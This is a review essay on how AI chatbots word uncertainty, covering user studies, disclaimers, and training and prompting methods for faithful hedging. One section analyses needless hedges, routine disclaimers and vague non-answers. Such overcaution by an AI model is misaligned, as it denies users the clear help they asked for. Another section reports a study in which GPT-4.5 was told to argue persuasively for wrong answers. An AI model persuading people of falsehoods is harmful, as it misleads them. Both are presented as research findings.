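In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between attempted verification, successful verification, and scepticism, which is recognising that an answer might be wrong. Their table lists 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. All of them examine reliance, but they credit only six with examining verification and two with examining scepticism. When reliance doesn't change in such a study, readers usually can't tell whether people missed the warning, ignored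 it, or checked and found nothing.

On harder questions, people who notice an error may still not know the right answer. Only 36% of first answers to the LSAT questions were right, so people who rejected bad advice usually went back to a wrong answer of their own. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study had the same problem.

Models also tend to express uncertainty on hard questions, which are often hard for the user too. A hedge about a capital city, which anyone can look up, is more useful than one about a legal argument the reader can't follow. Blanchard and colleagues find more reliable effects from features that make answers easier to check, such as cited sources, and from descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

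### Fifty rounds with Marvin

In the experiments described so far, each person used an AI only briefly, but regular users can learn how well its wording predicts whether it is right. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three games of 50 rounds, each with 25 new players. In every round, an AI agent called Marvin named the capital of a little-known country, using either a strengthener or a hedge. Players could rely on the answer, gaining one point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look it up later for no points. They then learned the truth. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero points.

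In the calibrated game, every right answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a hedge. In the early rounds, players relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. Over the whole game, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

During the first 20 rounds, Marvin put a strengthener on five wrong answers in the overconfident game and a hedge on five right ones in the underconfident game. From round 21 on, his wording was perfectly calibrated in both.

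| Game | Right choices while wording was unreliable | Right choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

The early scores partly reflect the game's design. If 10 of the first 20 answers were right, as in the game overall, a player who went by the wording alone could make at most 15 right choices out of 20, or 75%. In the overconfident game, 66% of strengthened answers were right, so relying on one gained an average of 0.32 points, and the best policy for someone who didn't know the capitals was to rely on all of them. Players relied on 81% of them, which Zhou and colleagues count as over-reliance because only 66% were right.

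Five early confident errors kept players below their potential for the next 30 rounds, even though Marvin's wording now perfectly indicated which answers were right. These players relied on hedged answers only 9% of the time, so most of their later mistakes were probably refusals of right answers that sounded sure. Players who had seen misplaced hedges recovered almost completely, possibly because they had only missed chances to win a point, while players who trusted a confident error lost one.

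The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to screen out careless ones, which probably makes the learning look faster and more complete than it would be for typical users. The games lasted only one sitting, so it is unclear whether the damage from early errors would fade over weeks. Real chatbots' wording is never perfectly calibrated, so their users have a much weaker pattern to learn.

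### Assistants with bad records

Marvin's players learned the correct answer after every round, which chatbot users rarely do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that feedback. American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

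In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed), or never (unhelpful). In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students then chose the assistant's answer.

| Last question | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
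| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, a bad record made the assistant much less persuasive, though students who were unsure still gave in to it more often than not. Without feedback, the record had no detectable effect. An assistant that had been wrong four times out of four talked students out of a right answer they were sure of 48% of the time. (The 10-point difference in favour of the unhelpful assistant could easily be chance.)

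Persuasion rates were high from the start, before the assistant had earned students' trust. With feedback, the rates fell as students saw it make mistakes. This fits the experiments with mock witnesses, in which people treated confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learned otherwise.

Students could sometimes recognise a false argument by its content. The first conversation in each of the first two experiments was always about a question the student felt sure of. Among students who disagreed with the assistant in that conversation, it persuaded 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, where they most needed help, students were no harder to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth.

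Students switched to a wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation with the assistant, compared with 17% when it only named an answer as correct. In another experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

In these experiments, the researchers told the assistant to persuade users and explicitly allowed it to say false things. An ordinary chatbot usually won't defend its mistakes so hard, so the percentages probably exaggerate how often users believe its errors. The experiments also didn't vary how sure the assistant sounded, so they can't show whether hedges would have made up for the missing feedback.

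Even without feedback, students had some sense of which assistants were less accurate. Afterwards, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the helpful one 3.0 and the mixed and unhelpful ones 4.0. In the first four conversations, students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 83% of the time with the helpful one and 53% with the unhelpful one. But on the last question, which they felt unsure about, they followed all three about equally often.

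## The cost of needless hedges and routine disclaimers

A chatbot can sound cautious without being in any doubt. Suppose someone tells it that he plans to put all his savings into one company's shares and asks for its opinion. Its reply might contain any of these:

| What the chatbot writes | Purpose | What it tells him |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the company reports its results next week, but I'm not certain of the date." | Reports doubt | He should check the date |
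| "I can see the appeal, though I'd perhaps spread the money more widely." | Softens disagreement | The answer is no, and "perhaps" is good manners |
| "This is general information, not financial advice." | Limits liability | The company doesn't want the blame if he loses money |
| "It depends on many factors, and everyone's situation is different." | Avoids taking a position | Almost nothing |

One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the chatbot looks everything up first. It would then know the date, so it would drop the hedge about the results. It would keep the polite "perhaps" because it would still disagree with him. It would also keep the disclaimer, whatever it found, and the vague reply, which contains nothing to look up.

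Vague answers are hard to object to because they are usually true. Many decisions depend on circumstances, but a useful answer names them, such as how soon an investor will need the money.

Readers can easily mistake a polite hedge for an expression of uncertainty. If a chatbot softens a warning with "perhaps", the user may think it isn't sure whether his plan is risky. A program that measures uncertainty by counting hedges will make the same mistake.

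### Polite hedges

Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for disagreeing in a way that shows you have considered the other person's view. It usually includes hedging. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people value receptiveness. They collected replies to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. All the replies said they were. Language models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, and 200 people compared the original and rewritten versions.

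People rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Rewriting replies by language models raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already polite. Besides adding hedges, the rewrites acknowledged the person's feelings and used more positive phrasing, so the gains can't all be attributed to the hedges.

Asking a model for a softer tone can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once in the user's words and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 meant that the model blamed the user equally in both, and a higher score meant that it blamed the user less when the user told the story. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote their answer first and softened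 the wording afterwards, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. Polite hedges are therefore fairly harmless when they are added after the model has reached its verdict, though readers still have to recognise them as politeness.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Even a hedge meant to express doubt can do harm when the answer is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment on this with 210 people in the UK. They read recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who couldn't see the board told the AI GPT-4.1 which of 24 similar pieces to place. After each of the AI's messages, participants chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to check it, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

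One group read messages that described the chosen piece without any hedge. A second group read the same messages, but the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, had added a hedge to about half of the messages about wrong moves. For a third group, the researchers based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty. They asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged in this way, 29 (69%) were wrong.

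| Moves | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with hedges | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hedges: wrong and hedged | 59% | 34% | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Researchers' hedges: right, none hedged | 79% | 74% | No |
| AI's hedges: wrong and hedged | 57% | 41% | No (p = 0.22) |
| AI's hedges: right but hedged | 87% | 49% | Not tested |
| AI's hedges: wrong and not hedged | 56% | 62% | Not tested |

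(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the hedges had no effect.)

The fall from 87% to 49% is the largest in the table but one of the least certain, because it rests on only 13 moves. Across all the right moves, the third group's acceptance rate was 18 points lower than that of the group without hedges, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). So the experiment doesn't establish that the AI's own hedges were worse than no hedges.

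The study shows that the AI's hedges were worse than the researchers' well-placed ones. With the researchers' hedges, people accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the AI's hedges, the gap was only 10 points. The difference between the two groups is statistically reliable.

The 69% precision is also only about five points better than random hedging, because 64% of all the moves were wrong. The AI's stated beliefs had an AUC of 0.5 on these moves, which is no better than chance.

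The figures give a rough idea of when such a hedge pays. A hedge on a wrong move cut acceptance by 16 points, and one on a right move cut it by 38. If accepting a wrong move is as bad as refusing a right one, and the move has a probability $p$ of being right, the hedge helps on average only when

$$16\,(1-p) > 38\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.30.$$

The hedges did about as much good as harm when only 31% of the hedged moves were right, so they would do net harm on answers that are usually right. This break-even accuracy is lower than the 57% and 70% from the medical questions with Copilot, perhaps because these participants had no way to look up the right piece. They had good reason to accept the right moves, since the description matched the instruction, but the hedge seems to have outweighed it. The formula overestimates the harm, though, because some people who didn't accept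 a move only wanted the AI to check it.

### Warnings about health answers

A general warning doesn't refer to any particular answer, so it can't wrongly flag one. It can only change how much people trust the whole system. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*.

A control group of 116 people saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read cards about the risks of language models. Each card described one risk and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question, with an explanation of what was wrong. Some people got cards about risks specific to health, and some got extra cards on how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five chats, on diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy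 eating.

| Average rating out of 5 | Usual line only | Detailed cards | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 | No (p = 0.227) |

Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect on either rating. In their written comments, many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how, which may be why confidence didn't rise.

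The effects also depended on what people already knew. In the control group, people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought low scorers' trust closer to high scorers', which looks like an improvement. Only high scorers were more confident after reading the cards. Zhou, Tu and colleagues didn't predict these patterns in advance, so the patterns are less certain than the main results.

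Two limits of the study matter here. The control group also saw a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show what the usual disclaimer does compared with none. The researchers measured people's confidence in their decisions but not whether those decisions improved, and someone who becomes less sure when to rely on a chatbot may have learned something.

### Warnings people stop seeing

The participants read the cards once, whereas a chatbot user may see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Most of the evidence on the effects of repetition comes from computer security, where people dismiss warnings about unsafe websites every day. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, since nobody needs to read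 the same text three times. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, which used brain scans, also reports that the brain responds less to a security warning the person has seen before.

According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can also tune out a warning they have never seen if it looks like familiar ones. If a chatbot expresses real doubt in the same form as its routine disclaimers, such as a sentence in the same place that begins "Please note", users who have learned to skip the disclaimers may skip the doubt too.

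There is less direct evidence from chatbots. Todkar showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice in which a disclaimer appeared at the top, at the end, in bold at the end, or not at all, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Its position made no reliable difference. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question was probably a poor measure of influence.

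More specific warnings may hold attention better. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second language model to check each chatbot exchange for problems such as overconfidence or possible invention. It highlights the passage and explains the concern. In a two-week trial, 45 frequent chatbot users found the tool useful and not very disruptive. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead them to visibly change how they used chatbots. The health cards similarly made people warier but no surer what to do about it.

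### What people want to read

Hedges can also put users off. In earlier experiments, people were less willing to return to a system that wrote "I'm not sure", and fewer wanted to work again with a hesitant agent than with a confident one.

People's main complaint about disclaimers seems to be that they don't help. Kelley and colleagues let survey respondents highlight the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. Four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, but the ratio for "AI can make mistakes" was only 1.5 to 1. The researchers describe people as disliking such reminders, though more people still marked this one as helpful than not. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check quickly, how often AI is wrong, and which topics it handles more reliably. A fixed sentence can't meet that last request, because it can't distinguish more reliable answers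 from less reliable ones.

### When every sentence is hedged

Some companies, particularly in regulated industries, may want a model to avoid definite claims. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule by telling two small models to avoid definitive claims and to use words such as "may", "might" or "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly. GPT-4o then compared the answers to 40 questions with the same model's ordinary answers and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The table shows how much the ratings fell under this rule and three others.

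| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge all claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Skip the greeting | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

Telling Qwen not to hedge lowered the rating by about a quarter, but telling it to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" lowered it more. So the loss probably has little to do with doubt. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that training ties a model's thorough answers to a familiar style, and that a rule against part of that style leads the model to plan a shorter answer. When they let models write freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", the rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the original length. They didn't try this with hedges, but Isley and colleagues similarly kept a model's verdict steady by softening the wording afterwards.

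The size of the loss is uncertain. GPT-4o, the grader, has marked hedged answers down in another test, so some of the drop may reflect its bias against hedging. Ten human evaluators confirmed that answers lost content under rules such as the ban on commas, but they didn't rate the hedged answers. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but larger ones may do no better. Under rules like the comma ban, Llama 3.3 70B lost 35% of its rating, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the loss is real, it adds to the main problem with uniform hedging, which is that it can't show readers which claims to check.

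### The case for disclaimers

Doctors have a good argument for a fixed warning. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, reports that a Stanford-led team found medical disclaimers becoming rare between 2022 and 2025. The team argues that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional medical advice, and that omitting the disclaimer may mislead patients.

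One argument for routine disclaimers is that even an accurate measure of a model's confidence won't detect whether its answer fits the user's circumstances. A model can be 99% sure, and right, that a painkiller is safe for most adults, while the person asking has a kidney condition she hasn't mentioned. A legal answer can be correct for one country and wrong for the user's. A sound rule about saving can be bad advice for someone with high-interest debts. A doctor, lawyer or financial adviser would ask about these circumstances first, and the disclaimer reminds the user that nobody has.

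A warning that names the missing fact is more useful than a routine disclaimer. "Ask a pharmacist first if you have kidney problems" is only a few words longer than "This is not medical advice", and it makes clear who should check before acting. But a model can't list every exception, so a general reminder that the answer doesn't account for the user's own case is still somewhat useful. A disclaimer may also protect the company, and liability for mistakes is a real concern. One participant in the study by Zhou, Tu and colleagues complained that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong".

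People who defend disclaimers tend to picture a worried patient who has rarely used a chatbot and may act on its answer tonight, while those who find them useless tend to picture a daily user who knows that it makes mistakes and has asked it to reword an email. Both kinds of user exist. Most of Kelley and colleagues' respondents knew that AI makes mistakes, but about a fifth thought it rarely or never did. The researchers advise against repeating the warning to regular users, but accept that newcomers may need it more often.

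Some policies require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) describes an opinion paper in which two researchers argue that such reminders could deepen the distress of isolated people who use chatbots for company. In the health experiment, the warning cards had the least effect when people wanted emotional companionship. They preferred a chatbot to a web search for this whether or not they had read the cards, whereas the cards moved them towards searching for medical questions.

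## Trials of remedies: prompts, training, rewriting and written rules

Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to hedge whenever it was unsure, then asked who produced the Indian film *Yuva*. It gave the wrong answer, "A.R. Rahman," without hedging, although its actual confidence in that answer was only 0.40. Several of its 20 further answers named Mani Ratnam, one of the film's producers.

Researchers have tried to fix answers like this by improving instructions, training models further, and editing answers before anyone reads them. They have also tried telling users why a system is uncertain. AI companies have written rules about when their models should express uncertainty.

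### Better instructions

Telling models to hedge when unsure had raised faithfulness only a little, so Liu and colleagues tried 12 elaborate prompts on five models. One told the model to imagine it was a light bulb that dims when its confidence is low. Another gave it a shy personality, and a third promised a reward for wording that matched its confidence. The best prompt for each model raised its average faithfulness score by 0.04 to 0.08.

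Their own method, MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions for another:

1. The researchers give a strong model (they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) a master prompt that asks for ten sets of instructions for expressing confidence faithfully.
2. The master prompt includes a strategy for the instructions to follow. One strategy is to make the model reflect on its confidence before it answers. Another is to tell the model that it is very good at sensing how sure it is, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. The most successful strategy combines this claim with a list of hedges and the probabilities that people attach to them, taken from the University of Illinois survey.
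3. A developer puts one of the resulting sets of instructions ahead of the user's question.

The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 models and 10 sets of questions. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

| Model | Told to hedge if unsure | With MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.67 |
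| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Tulu's improvement of 61% was the largest. Accuracy changed by only a few points for most models. Qwen's average of 0.69 was the best of all 14, but it is still below the 0.75 that a model could get by saying "maybe" about everything. The scores alone therefore don't show that the new hedges are on the answers that need them.

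Liu and colleagues also tested the list of hedges without the claims about self-knowledge, on four models and one set of questions. The list alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement. They conclude that the claims are crucial, but the results suggest that many models mainly lacked good words for expressing doubt.

Three graduate students who work on language models compared MetaFaith's wording with the wording produced by a simple instruction to hedge if unsure. In 120 comparisons, covering three models' answers to 40 questions, they preferred MetaFaith's wording 83% of the time. The researchers told them to judge how well the wording conveyed the model's confidence and to ignore whether the answers were right. The evidence for MetaFaith therefore consists of model scores and expert preferences, and nobody has shown that it helps people make better decisions.

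### Training with the reader in mind

A model can match its words to its confidence and still mislead a reader who interprets those words differently. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore judged a model by its readers' forecasts. Someone reads a long text by the model and then forecasts the answers to related questions. The model is *linguistically calibrated* if the text leads to calibrated forecasts, meaning that answers readers give a 70% chance are right 70% of the time.

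This turns a vague goal into something a developer can score. Suppose a claim has a probability $p$ of being true and the text leads the reader to give it a probability $f$. With the squared error from the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$p\,(1-f)^2 + (1-p)\,f^2$$

which is lowest when $f = p$. If $p$ is 0.3, a plain statement that fully convinces the reader has an expected penalty of 0.70. Wording that leaves her at 30% has a penalty of 0.21, and wording that makes her dismiss the claim altogether has one of 0.30. Training that rewards low penalties therefore discourages both overconfidence and needless hedging.

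*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 method first trained the model on example texts with hedges based on how consistently it answered, then used reinforcement learning to bring the hedges into line with accuracy. Scoring forecasts also captures effects that counting hedges would miss, such as the extra confidence people take from longer explanations. But a forecast reflects only perceived confidence, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, better judgements didn't lead to better answers.

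### Training on the model's own consistency

Eikema and colleagues aimed for faithfulness instead, so their method needs no answer key. It builds training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model a question and take one answer at random.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim, as the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
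4. Look up a hedge for that level of confidence on a fixed list.
5. Write the hedge into the claim and join the claims up again.

They did this ten times for each of 5,654 factual questions, skipping the second step because nearly all the answers contained a single claim, and then trained the model on the results. The examples keep the model's answers in their original proportions, so the training should change how the model words its answers but not which answers it gives.

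The table shows the researchers' list of hedges, based on the averages compiled by Vogel and colleagues. The last column shows how often one trained model, OLMo 2 13B, used each hedge when answering new questions.

| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 20–30% | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
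| 40–55% | Possible | 7.2% |
| 55–70% | Likely | 6.4% |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 80–90% | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 90–100% | Certain | 1.8% |

The training raised faithfulness much more than a prompt did:

| Version | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, told to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
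| Trained, hedge added after the sentence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A score of 0.78 is only a little above what a model would get by hedging every answer with "maybe", but this model varied its wording. If it had used the hedges in the proportions above without regard to its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63 (taking the middle of each range as the strength of the hedge). So its hedges seem to follow its confidence. The improvement also carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the same model scored 0.76 and 0.77.

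However, the trained model called more than half of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have been the director. Most people who read "unlikely" think of reasons why a claim is false, so some users might take the reply as a correction of something they never said. "Impossible" is worse, because a model that would repeat an answer less than 10% of the time has no grounds for ruling it out, and "I don't know" would be more accurate. The faithfulness score doesn't penalise "impossible", because the word counts as very low decisiveness and the model's confidence is also very low.

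A developer could choose better words. When Eikema and colleagues used a different list, with hedges such as "maybe" and "good chance", the score was 0.80. A version they trained to predict a number instead of choosing a hedge scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on the three sets of questions. Numbers and words therefore seem about equally easy to learn, so developers can choose whichever suits readers.

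Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on one set of questions (from 44.7% to 41.4%) and by less on the others. Marking was lenient, since an answer counted as right if it contained the correct name anywhere, even after "It is impossible that". Eikema and colleagues tested their method only with model scores on short factual questions. They warn that a trained model can still be confidently wrong, because the method reports the model's confidence without improving it.

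### Rewriting a finished answer

A developer can also edit a model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a searchable list of hedges. The method first estimates confidence in an answer from its wording, token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.

It then corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. If the original estimate is $\mu$, the corrected one is

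$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

where logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability, and the data determine $w$ and $b$. For example, with $w = 1$ and $b = -0.69$ the correction halves the odds, so an estimate of 40% becomes 25%. This is where the method departs from the previous one. Eikema and colleagues would word the answer at 40%, because that is how sure the model is, while Yeh and colleagues would word it at 25%, because that is how often such answers turn out to be right.

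Finally, the method finds the five hedges that best fit the corrected estimate and has a language model rewrite the answer using them. The list records each hedge's average meaning and how much readers disagree about it, so the method can avoid a word like "possible" when the estimate requires one that people interpret similarly.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five models and three sets of questions. When they estimated confidence by repeated sampling, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the set. When they fitted the correction on one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The rewritten answers kept their meaning about as well as when the editor received only the number, and their wording followed the estimate more closely.

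The readers in this study were three small language models, which the researchers had checked against human ratings. One was a version of Mistral 7B, which did no better than chance in another study at turning probability words back into numbers. The same models also rated the hedges for the list and judged the rewritten answers, so if they misread a word the same way both times, the method would appear to work even though people read the word differently. Yeh and colleagues call their main new measure "faithfulness", but it is closer to calibration, because it scores how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right.

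Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation here, because the model must answer every question 20 times before the user sees anything. Eikema and colleagues sample repeatedly only during training.

### Explaining the doubt

Readers can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful, but not what to look up. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed a method called CLUE to explain where a model's uncertainty comes from. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. CLUE calculates the model's uncertainty from the token probabilities of the possible verdicts. It then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words, to find pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that mattered to the verdict. Another model labels each pair as agreeing,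 disagreeing or unrelated, and the first model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

To test whether the explanations reflected the real causes of uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the text and measured how much each one changed the model's uncertainty. A good explanation should mention the words that changed it most. When they simply asked a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation between a word's effect and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. CLUE raised it to between 0.01 and 0.10, which is still weak.

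Twelve people ranked explanations from two versions of CLUE and one alternative. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, when chance alone would give 67%. CLUE did a little better on helpfulness, at 73%.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether such explanations change decisions. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two pieces of evidence they could open on the same page. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, made with CLUE and lightly edited, another read ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third got no explanation.

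| | Doubt explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated the explanations' helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The differences in the top two rows could easily be chance. Explaining the doubt did not make people rely on the AI less or more selectively, and it did not change how much they trusted it or how confident they felt. People found both kinds of explanation helpful, but they opened less of the evidence when they had one. Marks on reasoning steps also reduced checking in an earlier experiment.

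Everyone saw the certainty percentage, so the study shows only the effect of adding an explanation to it. The percentages influenced people, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was right, so following it didn't help here.

The explanations may also have added little because many participants had read the evidence and could see for themselves where it conflicted. Almost two thirds opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, far more than usually follow links to outside sources.

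Some of the explanations were also confusing. In one example, the AI rated as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One piece of evidence said that a professor had *not* said that a windmill would "never generate" that energy. The explanation listed this sentence as evidence against the claim, but listed the words "never generate" as evidence for it. A careful reader could tell that the AI's doubt came partly from misreading a denial, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic. Others probably just found the explanation contradictory.

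*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model did, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them reach their goals. CLUE slightly improved how well explanations reflected what the model did, and people rated its explanations as helpful, but the experiment did not find that they helped people reach their goals.

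### Written rules

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version included a rule called "Express uncertainty". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a guideline, which users and developers can easily override. The same list includes guidelines to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions, and a rule to provide information without giving regulated advice. That last rule gives a model some reason to add routine disclaimers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with false premises.

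The 2025 rule ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is the order that Fein and colleagues would expect of a sensible reward model, but the order alone doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected scores are

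$$\text{plain: } 4p \qquad \text{hedged: } 1 + 2p \qquad \text{no answer: } 2$$

With these scores, hedging is never the best choice. The model should answer plainly when $p$ is above 50% and decline when it is below. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring zero, a plain answer scores $8p - 4$ on average, and hedging is the best choice when $p$ is between 50% and about 83%. The rule therefore supports hedging only if confident errors are much worse than hedged ones, and how much worse depends on what the user plans to do.

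In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. This is close to faithfulness, although Anthropic also asks for confidence that fits the evidence. The constitution lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the faults of an unhelpful answer, so hedging everything would break the rules as much as never hedging.

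Evidence on whether models follow these rules is indirect. The tests described earlier suggest that two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, hedge too rarely in their default answers. This evidence is inconclusive because a model can be wrong without being unsure, and the tests include no recent count of hedges for Claude. A proper test would ask a model each question many times, then count how often it fails to hedge when its answers vary and how often it adds a needless caveat when they stay the same.

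### One answer, four choices

Anyone who wants to improve the reply about *Yuva* has to make several choices, which the remedies make in different ways.

The model's confidence was 0.40. Under the harsher of the two scoring schemes above, a hedged answer at that confidence is worth 1.8 points and declining is worth 2, so the choice between them is close. A doubtful name is probably more useful than none to a film fan who can check the credits in seconds, but it may not be to someone writing an obituary.

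A model can express uncertainty in words or as a number. The list of phrases used by Eikema and colleagues would turn the reply into "It is somewhat doubtful that A.R. Rahman was the producer of *Yuva*", which sounds like a denial. "Possibly A.R. Rahman" sounds more like an answer, but people disagree widely about what "possibly" means. "A.R. Rahman (about 40%)" is clearer, but the 40% is how often the model gives the same answer. If such answers are right only 25% of the time, 25% would be more useful to a user deciding whether to trust the name.

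**Which claims to mark.** Suppose a model writes, "*Yuva* is a Hindi film from 2004, produced by A.R. Rahman," and is sure of the language and the year but not the producer. Only the producer needs a hedge. Starting the sentence with "I think" would cast doubt on all three claims, and a reader might not know which one to check.

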